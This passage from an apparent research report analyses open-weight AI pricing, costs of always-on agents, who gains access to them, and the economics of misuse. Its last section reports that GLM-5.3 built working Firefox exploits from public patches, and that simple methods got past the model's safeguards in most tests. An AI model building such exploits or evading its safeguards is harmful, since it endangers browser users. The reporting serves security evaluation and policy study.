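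Running an agent around the clock costs 65% of the peak price on average. For output on V4 Flash, that average is $0.85, three times the old price. On V4 Pro, an hour of agent work with prompts averaging 80,000 tokens used to cost about 11 cents. It now costs 25 cents off-peak and 49 cents at peak. The average of 32 cents is still less than a quarter of the cost of the same hour on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

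DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". In its announcement, which traeai (2026) reposted, it said the cheaper off-peak rate would give customers more flexibility in scheduling their work. APIYI also attributes the change to a shortage of capacity rather than the cost of each token, noting that DeepSeek allowed each account only 500 simultaneous requests on Pro and 2,500 on Flash.

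A shortage during office hours would explain the peak rate but not why the off-peak price of output more than doubled. DeepSeek may have been short of machines at all hours, and it also had investors to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase on Flash as the end of a promotional launch price, which DeepSeek raised once customers had adopted the model. Google had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash a year earlier. The increase on Pro largely reversed the cut in May, leaving the peak price 14% above the April price and the off-peak price 43% below it. DeepSeek hadn't cut the price of Flash's output beforehand, so Flash customers were paying more for output than ever.

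### Did other hosts undercut DeepSeek?

Many hosts charged less than DeepSeek itself for output tokens. On 10 October, the price tracker *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed twelve hosts at $0.18 to $0.30 per million output tokens, less than half of DeepSeek's off-peak rate. Others, including Alibaba and Novita, charged $1.06 to $1.23, close to DeepSeek's peak rate.

Most of the cost of running an agent is input, though, and DeepSeek's price for cached input was still lower than most. The table compares DeepSeek's August prices, averaged over a full day, with four hosts' October prices. All four hosts store the weights at 8 bits.

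| Host of V4 Flash | New input | Cached input | Output | Hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamLake | $0.088 | $0.003 | $0.264 | $0.03 |
| DeepInfra | $0.06 | $0.015 | $0.18 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek | $0.28 | $0.009 | $0.85 | $0.11 |
| BaseTen | $0.13 | $0.028 | $0.26 | $0.13 |
| CoreWeave | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.28 | $0.28 |

*The hour assumes prompts averaging 80,000 tokens, as before. DeepSeek's input prices are converted from yuan.*

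BaseTen charges less than a third as much as DeepSeek for output, but the same hour of agent work costs about a fifth more there. At CoreWeave, it costs more than twice as much as at DeepSeek. Switching from DeepSeek to DeepInfra, the host with the lowest output price, would have saved a customer about a third. Choosing by the price of cached input instead could have led the customer to StreamLake and saved more than two-thirds.

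DeepSeek has since released a successor, V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists DeepSeek's own price on 8 October as $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Eight hosts charged less for output, while at least five charged twice DeepSeek's price for both. The tracker collected these prices shortly before 1 p.m. in Beijing, between the two peak periods. If DeepSeek also doubles this model's price at peak, those five hosts were charging its peak rate, which suggests that some hosts copy DeepSeek's prices rather than undercut them.

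By 4 December, OpenRouter listed V4 Flash at $0.27 for output, slightly below the price before the August increase. The input price nearly tripled on 3 December and fell back the next day, the latest of six changes in nine days. A switch between hosts is a more likely cause than the price cut by DeepSeek reported in the headline of overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter's listed price for such a model changes whenever it sends requests to a different host. Anyone who lets OpenRouter choose the host for an always-on agent should expect similar jumps in the bill.

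DeepSeek raised its prices, but because its weights are open, customers could keep using the same model elsewhere. When Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon in December, customers had to pay the higher price or switch to a different model.

### Do open-weight releases push proprietary prices down?

The best open-weight models are no longer priced far below proprietary ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same input and output prices as two mid-range proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Among proprietary developers, Anthropic has cut Fable's prices, while Google has raised prices.

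Du argues that each major open-weight release leads to measurable price cuts by proprietary competitors, but he doesn't test this claim. His main evidence is a statistical test on 60 historical prices, which shows a break in the trend in May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both came out that month. DeepSeek-V2 cost $0.14 per million input tokens, while GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. The test can't show which release mattered more, or whether either company was responding to the other. Du also finds that makers of open-weight models score better on a measure of quality for the price, but this mostly confirms that their models are cheap and provides little information about what competitors did.

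The release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 around the start of 2025, at about a tenth of established models' prices, is a better test. The response looks modest, far short of a price war. Zhang and colleagues found 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter from 20 January to 16 March 2025, of which five were DeepSeek's own and three were Meta's. Prices changed less often than in other periods, but the models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's became 9% cheaper on average, while the least expensive quarter became 5% more expensive.

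However, counting price cuts may miss much of the effect, because sellers rarely change the price of an existing model and instead release a new one. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, while the list prices of models already on sale, weighted by use, rose by 11% a year. A proprietary company under pressure from open-weight models would therefore probably respond through the price of its next model.

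The evidence that DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to lower its prices is also mixed. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for its earlier reasoning model o1. Four weeks later it released GPT-4.5 at $75 per million. OpenAI may have set either price without considering DeepSeek.

Any effect on prices is probably strongest among cheaper models, where open-weight models are close substitutes. Du estimates that the price of models costing under $0.50 per million input tokens halved every 1.1 years, and that of mid-priced models every 1.5 years, while the most expensive ones showed no clear trend. But open weights can't be the only reason for low prices among cheaper models, because proprietary models compete there too, and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs less than MiniMax M3.

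### Why always-on agents don't fit flat subscriptions

Companies that sell proprietary models also changed how they charge. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering third-party agent tools under its subscriptions, and it later gave subscribers a limited monthly credit for them. A flat price works only if most subscribers use much less than the heaviest ones, but an always-on agent can use more in a day than most people do in a month.

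The Pegatron engineer's Claude agents used $8,785 worth of tokens at list prices in 28 days, about as much as 44 people would pay for a $200 monthly plan. Anthropic would have spent less than that to serve the tokens. Suppose it spent a quarter of the list price, or about $2,200, and that an ordinary subscriber costs $60 a month to serve. With 100 subscribers on the $200 plan, the seller takes in $20,000 a month. If five of them run agents like these, the seller spends $16,700 and makes a profit. If seven do, it spends about $21,000 and loses money.

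Raising the price doesn't solve this, because light users leave first, which raises the average cost of serving those who remain. The seller can instead limit usage, charge heavy users by the token, or exclude the tools that make heavy use easy.

An outside tool that manages the cache badly can be especially costly for the seller. The seller can design its own agent program to avoid cache misses, but it has little control over anyone else's.

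Flat plans also give users no reason to avoid busy hours, because work costs them the same at any time of day. Agents that run all night could use machines that would otherwise be idle, and DeepSeek encourages this by charging half price during off-peak hours.

### What buyers choose

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. It found that open-weight models' share of tokens rose to about a third by late 2025. Over the preceding year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% and other open-weight models 13.7%. More than half of open-weight use was for role-play and storytelling rather than work.

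Those shares may be out of date. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter handled about 124 trillion tokens in the second half of 2025 and nearly 1,600 trillion in fifteen weeks from July 2026.

Open-weight models account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens because they cost less per token. For example, if they had a third of the tokens at a fifth of the average proprietary price, they would account for 9% of spending. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone accounted for 47% of OpenRouter's tokens and 83% of its paid revenue, leaving at most 17% of that revenue for all other models, open-weight and proprietary.

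OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, either. Most are software developers who chose a marketplace because it lets them switch models easily, by editing one line of text. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the makers' own apps, which probably makes open-weight models look more popular than they are. But the data also leave out anyone who runs a model privately, such as Pegatron or Airbnb, which has the opposite effect.

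Aubakirova and colleagues also compared each model's price with its use. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and they conclude that demand responds weakly to price. The comparison can't show what would happen if a seller cut its price, because the models differ in much more than price. Better models tend to cost more, so differences in quality hide much of the effect of price. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small and older open-weight model, but customers used it roughly 9,000 times as much because it was far more capable.

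Timing and caching distort the comparison further. A model released in October had less time to accumulate use than one released in January. The prices are what customers paid after discounts for cached text, so heavy use by agents can lower a model's measured price, just as a lower price can increase use by agents. The researchers say they did not try to establish cause.

Zhang and colleagues compared models sold in the same week, adjusting for capability, speed and several other differences. A 10% lower price was associated with about 7.5% more use, over ten times the unadjusted figure. This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the extra use, because the adjustment can't capture everything customers value. They also studied price changes by proprietary sellers. Once customers had had time to switch, a 10% cut was followed by an increase of nearly 10% in a model's share, with a plausible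 range of 4% to 17%.

By the same estimates, the best models' measured capability rises by about one unit a year, and customers are much more sensitive to capability than to price. A model four months behind the leader would therefore have to cost roughly 40% to 75% less to attract as much use. For an hour of agent work with 80,000-token prompts, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 62% less than Fable 5.2, which is within that range. Programmers are more sensitive to capability than other customers, so the discount may need to be larger for coding agents.

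## Who gains access to large-scale agent work?

In late 2026, $1,000 a month could run seven agents around the clock on the cheap open-weight model MiniMax M3, but not even one on Claude Fable 5.2. Open weights therefore let individuals and small organisations run continuous agents they couldn't otherwise afford. The largest buyers keep their lead, because everyone can run more agents when the price falls. A company that spends 5,000 times as much can still run about 5,000 times as many agents, though it may need thousands of people to check the agents' work and may have little use for the extra agents on any single project.

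### Which gaps open weights can close

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe three dimensions on which users differ. Availability is whether someone can get an agent and use it. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, behaviour and ability to use tools. Quantity is how many agents the user can run. Sharp and colleagues count quantity separately because directing many agents is more like managing a workforce than using a better tool, and because agents working for different people may compete directly.

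Open weights improve access most by keeping models available. In the summer of 2026, US export controls made Anthropic's Fable unavailable, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might also let companies sell only weakened agents abroad, but neither could weaken a copy that a user already has.

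Some users can't send their data abroad. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. A ministry in one of them can run an open-weight model in its own data centre, but it can use a proprietary model only if the maker or a licensed host has suitable servers in the country.

Most users of open weights don't need anyone's permission. But besides the rule for large hosts, Kimi K3's licence keeps K2's requirement that very successful products display the model's name (许, 2026, *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停*). Governments could also restrict the models, though Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

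Someone with a downloaded model still needs agent software, a safe place to run its tools, and the skill to set them up. Moonshot released part of this software with K3. Its AgentENV gives each agent a temporary, isolated computer, and Moonshot created 51 million of these while training and testing the model. These computers can spend up to 98% of their time waiting for the model's next instruction, so AgentENV pauses them to free up memory and can restart them in as little as 49 milliseconds, according to 许. This could save a lot of money for someone with hundreds of agents, because token prices don't include the computers where agents run their tools.

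Websites can also refuse agents, whichever model the agents use. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how X's head of product threatened to ban people who automate their accounts with tools like OpenClaw. Amazon restricts automated access in its terms and has sued the AI company Perplexity over the issue. A preliminary injunction in that case points towards a rule that an agent needs the website's permission as well as its user's. If courts adopt that rule, people who run a model on their own machine could still be barred from using an agent to shop on sites that refuse permission.

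Open weights also improve the quality available to people who can't afford the best proprietary models, but they don't make it equal for everyone. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But the best open-weight models cost more than the cheapest ones. *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击* (许, 2026) reports that in July the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for Kimi K3 and about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek has raised its prices since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

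Users who run models on their own hardware give up more capability. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. A small firm that has to keep its data in-house may therefore have a much weaker agent than a competitor that can pay for a hosted model by the token.

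The quality gap between open-weight and proprietary models may be closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary ones. If both trends continued from September 2026, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But their lag on broader indexes has stayed at around four months, which is a reason to doubt that forecast.

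### How many agents a budget buys

Open weights affect how many agents a buyer can run by affecting the price. The table shows how many agents could run continuously on three monthly token budgets, at the hourly costs worked out earlier for prompts that average 80,000 tokens. Those costs are $0.19 for MiniMax M3 at July 2026 prices, $1.35 for Kimi K3.1 Pro at October prices and $3.55 for Claude Fable 5.2 at November prices.

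| Monthly spending on tokens | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | 7 agents, 1.3 reviewers | 1 agent, 0.2 reviewers | 0.4 agents, 0.1 reviewers |
| **$50,000** | 360 agents, 68 reviewers | 50 agents, 10 reviewers | 19 agents, 4 reviewers |
| **$5 million** | 36,000 agents, 6,900 reviewers | 5,100 agents, 960 reviewers | 1,900 agents, 370 reviewers |

*A month is 730 hours. Reviewers spend one hour a day on each agent and work 160 hours a month. Their pay is extra.*

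An hour a day is the low end of the time one person spent supervising the ten-week research project described earlier. It is only a rough guide, since some agents produce work that takes all day to check and others run for days without producing anything. The 0.4 agents in the first row means one Fable agent working about nine hours a day.

On M3, the cheapest model, review costs far more than tokens. At the $35 an hour assumed in the Pegatron study, checking one agent's work costs about $1,060 a month, while its tokens cost $139 on M3 and $2,590 on Fable. If the $50,000 has to cover both review and tokens, it pays for 41 agents on M3 or 13 on Fable. That is about 3 times as many agents on M3, compared with 19 times as many when the money covers only tokens. The ratio falls further if M3's work takes longer to check than Fable's.

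People who work alone will usually run out of time to check their agents before they run out of money for M3's tokens. At an hour per agent, someone working full-time can check about five agents. Running five costs roughly $690 a month on M3, $4,900 on Kimi K3.1 Pro and $13,000 on Fable 5.2. So a person with a modest budget can run as many agents on M3 as they can supervise, while running that many on Fable would take the budget of a small company.

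### What large projects have cost

| Project | Model | Work done | Cost of running the model | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | Agents in GitHub's Copilot | Over 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus colleagues |
| Bun | Mostly Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | 535,000 lines translated in 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer |
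| Pegatron | GLM-5.1 and 5.2 (open-weight) | 80,000 lines in 28 days | $2,560 to $10,752 in chip rent | One engineer |
| Airbnb | Two Qwen3 models (open-weight) | Millions of customer conversations a month | About $200,000 a year | Not included |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used Copilot to translate the software behind its Copilot agents into the programming language Rust, as Toub (2026) describes first-hand in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Toub estimates that the project took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). He thinks it would once have taken a whole team a year or two (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). The token bill comes to about $36,000 a month, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

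GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and connected the new code to other software (*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). Nobody read all 800,000 lines, which would have taken one person ten months at 500 lines an hour. Instead, GitHub divided the work into 128 sets of changes and relied on automated tests as well as human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026).

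*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one person used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. Sumner spent most of his time reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. He estimates that the same job would have taken a small team a full year.

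Tests did most of the checking. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, which worked regardless of the language the rest of the program was written in. When the full suite first ran on the new code, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did.

If one person could always oversee 64 agents, the 360 agents in the budget table would need six people instead of 68, and the 36,000 would need about 560 instead of 6,900. But most users don't have a million checks ready to use. Sumner also had advantages that are hard to buy. He created Bun and knew its code thoroughly, and he could use Fable 5 before its release because Anthropic had bought the company.

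The Bun project used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion cached input tokens (Willison, 2026). At late-2026 prices, excluding cache storage fees, the same tokens would cost about $89,000 on Fable 5.2, $33,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro and $4,800 on MiniMax M3. The open-weight figures assume that cached input costs a tenth as much as new input.

They also assume that a cheaper model could finish the job with the same number of tokens, which nobody has shown. M3 could use ten times as many tokens and still cost about half as much as Fable, but the lower price wouldn't help if it couldn't pass the hardest tests.

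Pegatron's open-weight project in the table was a tenth of the size of GitHub's and consisted of ordinary development rather than translation. Its chips cost between 3 and 13 cents per line of code, not counting the extra repairs that GLM's code needed, compared with 12 cents for the same engineer's work with Claude, though lines of code are a crude measure. Airbnb's assistant, also open-weight, operates on a far larger scale, but Airbnb is a big company with its own engineers and customer data. These cases show that open-weight models can handle large volumes of work, but not that a small firm could do what Airbnb did.

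### What more agents add

More agents can help in two ways. Several can attempt the same task, or they can divide a project between them.

If n agents attempt a task independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

In the earlier hypothetical case, the cheap agent succeeds 40% of the time for $1, and the expensive one succeeds 70% of the time for $13. Three cheap attempts cost $3 and have a 78% chance of producing at least one good result. If a program can tell which result is good, running the cheap agent three times is much better value than running the expensive one once.

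But agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the cheap agent averages 40% because it completes half the tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. A hundred attempts at every task would raise its average only to 50%, still below one attempt by the expensive agent. Real tasks probably fall somewhere in between, since Bai and colleagues found many that none of their models could solve.

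Research on groups of agents supports this. Sharp and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks, especially the harder ones. Two studies from 2026 found that the benefit can be much smaller when the agents are very similar. Mixed groups do better, and several small models can sometimes outperform a single large one. Open weights should make mixed groups easier to build, because a user can cheaply combine models from several makers.

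Dividing a project has limits too. Suppose agents have to do a tenth of the work one step at a time and can share the rest equally. The project then takes this fraction of the time that one agent would need:

**0.1 + 0.9/n**

The project takes 11.4% of the time one agent would need when 64 agents work on it, 10.3% with 360 agents, and 10.0% with 36,000. A company that spends $5 million a month would finish only about 2% sooner than one that spends $50,000.

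Sumner ran into practical limits well before that, and buying more tokens would not have solved them. Soon after he started the main run, his agents began to interfere with each other's unsaved work. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the code, so he made four copies and put 16 agents on each. At times, one agent's slow search froze the disk for minutes.

Large organisations avoid the limit by running many separate projects. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), Uber's agents removed more than 16,000 obsolete feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) and over a million lines of code. Removing one flag seldom depends on removing another, so adding agents could keep speeding up the work until people couldn't review the changes fast enough. After automated checks, the team that owned each piece of code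 still had to review the change. Uber could spread the reviews over many teams, whereas a firm with three programmers would need months to finish them.

A small user may have few such jobs. A freelance translator with seven agents might have enough work for two. This limits what the translator gains from cheap agents, but it also means a rich competitor's extra agents do little to improve any single translation.

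The number of agents matters more when users compete for something fixed. Suppose residents with seven agents and a property company with 36,000 send comments to a public consultation, and each agent writes the same number. The residents write 0.02% of the comments. If both sides used Fable instead, the residents would have 0.4 agents and the company 1,900, and the residents' share would be the same. Cheaper agents don't help the residents unless the officials weigh the arguments instead of counting the comments.

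### Do cheap agents narrow the gap?

The argument that cheap agents could reduce inequality rests mainly on low entry costs. Wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give everyone similar help, for example by comparing prices, challenging unfair charges or dealing with paperwork. A first agent probably adds more to the life of someone with no assistant than a thousandth agent adds to a company, so the gap in what people get done could narrow even if the company's lead in number of agents stays the same.

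Agents may, however, be worth more to those who already have other advantages. Sharp and colleagues point out that users who have a model's weights are still limited by computing power, engineers and expertise, and richer users have more of all three. A large firm can also use its private data to improve its agents, attract more customers and collect more data. The projects above fit this argument, since experienced engineers ran them and Bun depended on a test suite built over years.

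SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their software. It found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla counts a model as open if its weights can be downloaded. But only 51% of the developers using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

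That 12-point gap depends heavily on company size. Among professional developers, production rates for closed models rose from 54% in firms with up to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000. For open models, the rate stayed between 53% and 57%. Small firms therefore had about the same production rate with either kind, and nearly all of the large firms' advantage was in closed models.

SlashData concludes that better tools would help open models more than money would, because if money were enough, large enterprises could pay to overcome the obstacles. Other explanations are possible, such as large companies preferring closed models that come with security certificates and a support contract. Still, the results count against the idea that only big companies can make open models work.

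The survey's figures are much less informative about how much agent work firms run. A firm with one agent in production counts the same as a firm with a thousand, and many of the products in the survey may not involve always-on agents. The survey also leaves out firms without developers, which may find it hardest to use open-weight models.

Among developers using open models, 27% named infrastructure cost as an obstacle, 26% named security and legal compliance, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. These differences are too small to show that cost is the main problem. According to Mozilla, developers who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those still using them, but they named operational problems more often. Only 17% of developers said the models weren't good enough.

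Third-party hosts handle much of this operational work for small firms, which probably widens access more than the right to run the model at home does.

### Access in poorer countries

The cost of infrastructure was a similar problem almost everywhere in Mozilla's survey, but other obstacles varied.

| Share of developers naming each obstacle | North America | Western Europe and Israel | Greater China | South Asia | South America |
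|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 26% | 25% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 27% | 20% | 18% | 39% | 28% |
| Complexity of deployment | 24% | 27% | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Lack of specialised support | 16% | 17% | 21% | 31% | 23% |
| No major obstacle | 21% | 9% | 16% | 5% | 4% |

In North America, 21% of developers had no major difficulty, compared with 4% in South America and 5% in South Asia. Developers in South Asia were almost twice as likely as those in North America to lack specialised support. Wealth can't explain the whole pattern, because Western Europe, at 9%, was closer to South America than to North America. Mozilla gives no separate figure for Africa. Developers who already build AI products are also likely to have better access than most people in their countries.

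Token prices are usually the same worldwide but wages vary, so choosing a cheap model matters more where wages are low. If a reviewer earns $5 an hour instead of $35, checking one agent for an hour a day costs about $150 a month. Including tokens, the total is $290 on MiniMax M3 and $2,740 on Fable 5.2. The total on Fable is about nine times as high, compared with three times at the $35 wage.

They also change which work is worth automating. At $5 an hour, a full-time employee earns $800 a month. A Fable agent's tokens cost as much as three such employees, so an employer would use the agent only for work that those employees couldn't do, or couldn't do fast enough. An M3 agent's tokens cost about a sixth of one salary.

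Expertise may still decide who benefits. Sharp and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which generative AI affected entrepreneurs' results unevenly. But they also note that ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries because people could use it in ordinary language. If agents become as easy to use, technical skill will matter less, though users will still need to know their own business well enough to recognise a bad result.

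Open weights also allow uses that no company would find profitable. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who identify cassava diseases with a model that works offline on a phone. These are small, specialised models rather than agents. Few phones could run an agent capable of long tasks, so a country that wants to use such agents needs data centres or a good connection to someone else's.

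Export controls on AI chips can make it difficult to run open-weight models within a country, even where the weights are free. If the country also requires sensitive data to stay within its borders, organisations there can't process that data on machines rented abroad. In late 2026, renting enough chips for GLM-5.2 cost dozens of times as much as renting two desktop machines that could hold MiniMax M2.5, so a small organisation in such a country would probably have to use a weaker model.

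### Universities and public computing

For years, universities have had much less computing power than the largest AI companies. In a 2024 paper cited by Sharp and colleagues, Besiroglu and colleagues ask whether this gap threatens academic scrutiny of AI. Nearly all universities still cannot train a leading model, but they can run an agent on one. A group with $1,000 a month could keep one agent busy on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is within about three months of the best proprietary models on one index.

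Running the agents' experiments may cost much more than running the agents themselves, as it almost certainly did in Zhang's month-long projects. With cheaper tokens, a university can use agents to generate more ideas, but it has no more machines to test them on. A company with spare chips can test far more.

Governments have begun to pay for some of this computing. Mozilla reports public investment in open AI by the European Union, Canada and India, and the Swiss consortium mentioned earlier trained its model on public supercomputers. However, giving people agents to use is a separate expense from training a national model, and it continues for as long as people use the agents.

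Based on token prices, an hour of agent work a day for one million people would cost about $69 million a year on MiniMax M3, $490 million on Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1.3 billion on Fable 5.2. Giving each person an agent that runs around the clock would cost 24 times as much, or about $1.7 billion a year on M3 and $31 billion on Fable. A government could negotiate lower prices, but demand on that scale might exceed the supply of chips and push prices up.

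Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, a proposal to give every citizen the right to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones or more of them. They ask whether governments should run a public agent or subsidise private services, and they warn that relying on a single provider could leave a government unable to switch. Open weights reduce that risk, because a government could have several hosts bid to run the same model and later switch hosts without changing the agent people were used to.

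Users could also need human help, which might cost more than the tokens. If each of the million users needed one hour of help a month, at $35 an hour, this would cost $420 million a year, about six times as much as M3's tokens for an hour of work a day. Almost a third of South Asian developers in Mozilla's survey lacked specialised support, and people who aren't developers are likely to need more of it.

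## Does cheap agent work make large-scale misuse affordable?

Cheap agents lower the cost of trying to break into a computer, which makes smaller targets worth attacking and lets an attacker try many more of them. They help much less with the rest of a crime, such as collecting the money and avoiding arrest. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Documented real-world attacks with open-weight agents have achieved little so far, but attackers who run a model privately are hard to spot.

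### When an attack pays

An attempt pays on average when its chance of success, p, times the value of a success, V, exceeds its cost, c:

**p × V > c**

An attack is therefore profitable on average only if the target is worth more than c ÷ p. Suppose a skilled criminal's time costs $5,000 per attempt, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The criminal profits only from targets worth more than $50,000. An agent that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds only one time in fifty profits from any target worth more than $2,500. For the price of one attempt by the criminal, the agent can try 100 targets, with an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The same arithmetic applies to fraud.

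Attackers also avoid most of the checking that reduces an honest user's savings. A break-in usually either works or doesn't, so a program can check the result and nobody has to review the failed attempts.

But an attacker needs more than computing. Someone has to find a way to reach the targets, set up the agent and recognise a useful result. Stolen data is worth nothing until someone buys it, and stolen money has to pass through accounts that the police can't trace. Let k be the cost of turning one success into money, and r the expected cost of punishment for each attempt. The smallest worthwhile target is then worth:

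**k + (c + r) ÷ p**

If k is $2,000 and r is $30, the threshold is $52,300 for the criminal and $6,000 for the agent. Free computing would lower the agent's threshold only to $3,500. Spies don't need to sell what they steal, and their government may protect them from arrest, so cheap computing removes a larger share of their costs.

The price difference between open-weight and proprietary models matters most for attacks that nearly always fail. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the costs of security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. If one attempt in ten succeeded at those prices, the tokens for each success would cost $125 with Claude or $2.80 with DeepSeek, both small sums beside the other costs of a crime.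 If one in a thousand succeeded, they would cost $12,500 or $280. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but the task would still cost less than $3.50 at its peak rates.

A full run through AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, but V4 Pro didn't get as far as the other two.

### A $1,000 attack on Firefox

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive it. During this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap, anyone who studies the fix may be able to work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

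*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) had released the model in August. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until they ship, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), so the model had to work out which changes were security fixes. Epoch gave it the current Firefox release, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. Epoch first told it to look for fixes that users hadn't yet received, then let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without a click.

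It succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A release stayed current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who needed the full 48 hours would have had four or five days to use the result. They would have had longer against people who update late.

The $1,000 is a fixed cost, because the same exploit works on anyone running that Firefox release. If each victim's data were worth 50 cents, the attacker would need 2,000 victims to recover it, or 0.001% of Firefox's 200 million users. Someone would still have to bring those victims to the attacker's page.

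An attacker starting from nothing would also spend more than $1,000. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six exploits. An attacker's true cost probably lies between the two figures and would fall with every release, since most of the preparation is needed only once.

The six successes weren't fully independent either, because the attacks on the most recent releases all relied on the same unpublished second flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Epoch spent around another $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better prompt or a stronger open-weight model.

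Proprietary models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations, built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The Decoder reported that Anthropic estimated the price of turning a month's fixes into exploits at "a few thousand dollars". GLM-5.3 therefore made such attacks available to anyone who could download it or pay a host, but it didn't make them dramatically cheaper.

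Its safeguards did little to prevent this. Epoch presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch's experience also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

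### What a six-month lag gives defenders

GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. Mantell and Stewart place it between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). Barry's lag of six to seven months is based on these scores, some of which depend on only a few tests. AISI has made similar comparisons, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

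| Test | Open-weight model | Proprietary model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
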